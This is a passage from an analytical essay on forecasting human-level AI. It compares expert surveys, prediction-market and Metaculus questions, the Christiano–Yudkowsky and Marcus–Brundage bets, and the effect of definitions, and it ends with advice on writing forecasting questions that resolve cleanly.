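| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 respondents put full automation of jobs 69 years later than machines that can do every task. These dates make little sense together if a job is made up of tasks, because machines that can do every task could then do every job. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about jobs had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

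The form of the question also mattered. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

In another survey, run in 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues set a bar closer to median human level. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machines had to be collectively better than "the median human paid to do that task" at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This means the median worker in each job, who is usually much better at it than the median adult. AI Impacts warns that the rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with its own.

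### The order they expected

The surveys also included a question about when AI would "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today". The AI's work had to include "generating the theorems to prove", so it couldn't just prove theorems that other people had proposed. The 2023 survey added a question about solving a long-standing problem from a list, such as one of the Clay Institute's prize problems, without further human input.

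| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | about 2022 | by 2033 | the first date was too early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | by 2033 | Olympiad gold in 2025, then research results |
| Wire a new house | not asked | about 2040 | physical work is still AI's clearest gap |
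| Prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | about 2059 | about 2045 | theorems in 2026; choosing them not yet measured |
| Solve a long-standing problem | not asked | about 2050 | Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |

In 2016, researchers expected robots to fold laundry about 38 years before AI could do a mathematician's work. The date they predicted for laundry passed, and in 2023 researchers were still forecasting when robots would be able to fold it. They expected AI to do research mathematics only about two years before machines could do everything.

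The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem five years after it could do routine publishable research. The long-standing problem sounds harder but was solved first, because that milestone doesn't require AI to choose which theorems to prove. As a group, the respondents also expected this milestone three years after machines could do every task, which is impossible if mathematics is a task. Each person answered only a few of the questions, so it's possible that no individual made that mistake.

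Later forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Clay prize problem by 2040, but this happened in less than a year.

### A bet on the Olympiad

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year up to 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded.

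Most forecasters had agreed with Christiano. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), experts in its 2022 tournament gave this outcome an 8.6% chance. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 2.3%.

Yudkowsky's win is modest evidence that he understands AI better than Christiano does. He thought the result twice as likely as Christiano did, so it should double the odds an observer gives to his view over Christiano's. A failure would have moved the odds the other way by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano cautioned that neither man had thought very carefully about the question. But he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

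Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of those years, and on this he was right. In 2025 neither company's model solved problem 6. DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved a very hard problem 6 in 2024, in a way that Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* describes as brute force. But that solution didn't count, because Christiano's rule picked problem 3 as the hardest whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were that year.

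An IMO gold medal is an awkward milestone because the score it requires depends on how well that year's students do. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The same models might have missed gold with a different set of problems.

Small differences in wording also changed the answer to what looked like the same question:

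- Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on a prediction market, was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged success. It did.
- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* required a model that the public could already use. Its creator ruled that none had come close.
- *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* relied on two organisations with their own challenges, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. Traders there came to price "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

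### Weak and strong AGI on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires one system to do four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises these tasks. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports how the business professor Ethan Mollick judged progress in February 2026.

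| Criterion | Mollick's judgement |
|---|---|
| Persuade judges in a typed conversation that it is the human, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | met by GPT-4.5 |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | met by GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the exam pages | met by GPT-4 |
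| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | not met |

Mollick credits three different models, but the question requires a single system. The wording that the software designer Andy Matuschak copied into his notes also requires the system to be "unified" enough to explain its reasoning on the other tests. Newer models could presumably pass the first three tests together, so the old video game may be the only test left. In September 2025 the median forecast was April 2027, with half of the probability between January 2026 and May 2030.

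The stronger question has four harder criteria:

- A two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine.
- Assembling a complicated model car from its instructions, using a robot.
- At least 75% in every subject of a broad academic exam, and 90% on average.
- At least 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each.

A copy of the question on Manifold can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

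The car requirement makes this partly a forecast about robotics. The exam requirement is harder than it looks, because few adults could score 75% in every academic subject. But neither question requires original research, so an AI could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still fail both.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasts on questions like these moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even when the questions include robotics. Some people doubt that meeting the criteria would mean much. In April 2026, a very small market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator wouldn't be comfortable using the term "AGI" for the first system to meet them.

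### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by then. The tasks require very different levels of human ability.

| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Most adults | follow a new film; follow a new novel; learn the basics of a new video game within hours |
| Trained professionals | write accurate short biographies; write legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description; convert published proofs into a form a computer can check |
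| Very few people | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries |

The last three are also the hardest to judge. A panel of judges will settle questions such as whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and a person guided the work.

Brundage gave Marcus odds of ten to one. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000. Brundage would therefore need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Brundage and the forecasters were considering the same ten tasks and the same judges, so they differed mostly in how fast they expected AI to improve.

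The bet also lets different AI systems do different tasks, which makes its milestone easier to reach. Marcus made a narrower prediction in 2025, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, that "no single system" would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year.

### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has one of the most detailed definitions of AGI in any forecast. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025, so the bar won't rise if AI makes workers better. (A footnote describes the bar as "the top human performance", which would be higher still.)

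The median expert gave AGI an even chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5). With it, they put the 75% point at 2065, so without it, an even chance would come in the late 2050s.

The question also resolves only when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so a panel slow to recognise AGI would make the resolution date later, however capable the systems were.

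The Institute collected these answers in April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. AI was already improving quickly. Experts predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

| Forecasters | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
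| AI researchers, 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | beat 90th-percentile professionals at most non-physical tasks in every such occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| People who forecast 2025's progress for the AI Futures Project | every cognitive task, better than humans | 2030 |

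The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its milestone is arguably harder to reach than the Institute's, since it covers every cognitive task and allows no failures, but its forecast date is 20 years earlier. The definitions can't explain the earlier date, so the respondents presumably expected much faster progress. People with such views may have been more eager to take part.

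Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, found a similar disagreement about another milestone, the ability to make a Nobel-level discovery. Among the company's staff who responded, 91% expected AI to reach it by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

### Definitions or beliefs?

Nobody can say what share of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions, because different groups answered different questions. In one survey, changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the date by 69 years, though the questions people answered first may explain some of that. Experts still disagree a lot when the wording is fixed. Across all of Murphy and colleagues' questions, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting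 and Scenario Analysis* adds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Short-term results haven't shown which forecasters are right about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected it by 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as accurately as people who expected it later. The two groups agree more about next year's benchmark results than about what those results will lead to. For example, a forecaster may accept that models will soon pass most computer-based tests and still think it will take decades of research to build AI that can learn a job over several months.

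### Does a jagged technology have an arrival date?

If AI exceeds people in some abilities decades before it matches them in others, there seems to be no single date when it reaches "human level". Elon Musk once predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* rated this mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge.

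A definition that requires every task avoids this problem. If AI reaches the bar on task i in year Tᵢ, then it has reached the bar on all n tasks in the year

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

This is a definite date even if progress is uneven, as long as AI never loses an ability it has gained. If newer models do lose old skills, T should instead be the first year in which one system can do everything on the list. The list also has to leave out tasks that only a human can do by definition, such as serving on a jury, because otherwise there would be no such date. Grace and colleagues tell respondents to ignore these tasks.

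The reply shows that the date is coherent, but the date may not be very useful. It depends entirely on the slowest task, which could be as minor as playing an old video game. In the example with ten independent axes, the first ability would probably arrive 38 years before the last. A government preparing for automated hacking or mass unemployment couldn't wait for the last one. A single date is most useful for questions that depend on every ability, such as when machines could run a company without any people.

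### Writing a question that resolves cleanly

The AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, so the author of a forecasting question has to supply one. The disputes above suggest what it should specify:

- **The people.** Name the group, the percentile and the year of the comparison, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.
- **The tasks.** Fix the list in advance, and say whether AI must pass all of them or only some.
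- **The system.** Say whether one system must do everything, whether the public must be able to use it, and what tools, human help, time and money it may use.
- **The judge.** Name whoever will decide, with a substitute in case they stop work or never run the test.
- **The deadline.** Say whether the test must take place by then, or only be feasible. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, a task counts as feasible if a leading company could achieve it within a year, even if none tries.

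An examiner can't test a system on every task but can test it on a random sample. A system that fails 1% of all tasks has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 random ones in a row (0.99³⁰⁰), so a perfect score on 300 is good evidence that the system fails very few tasks.

A forecasting question about the median adult could be "By 31 December 2029, will a single AI system on public sale have matched or beaten the median of a random sample of 1,000 US adults on each of these ten tests, under the same time limits and without human help?" A question about mathematicians could be whether specialists, without knowing who wrote each paper, will rate ten papers an AI wrote on questions it chose at least as highly as the median paper from a random sample of university mathematicians.

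Forecasters should give a probability for each of the ten tests as well as for all ten together. Someone who puts each test at 80% and the whole set at 70% must think the axes will improve together, and others can dispute that belief directly.
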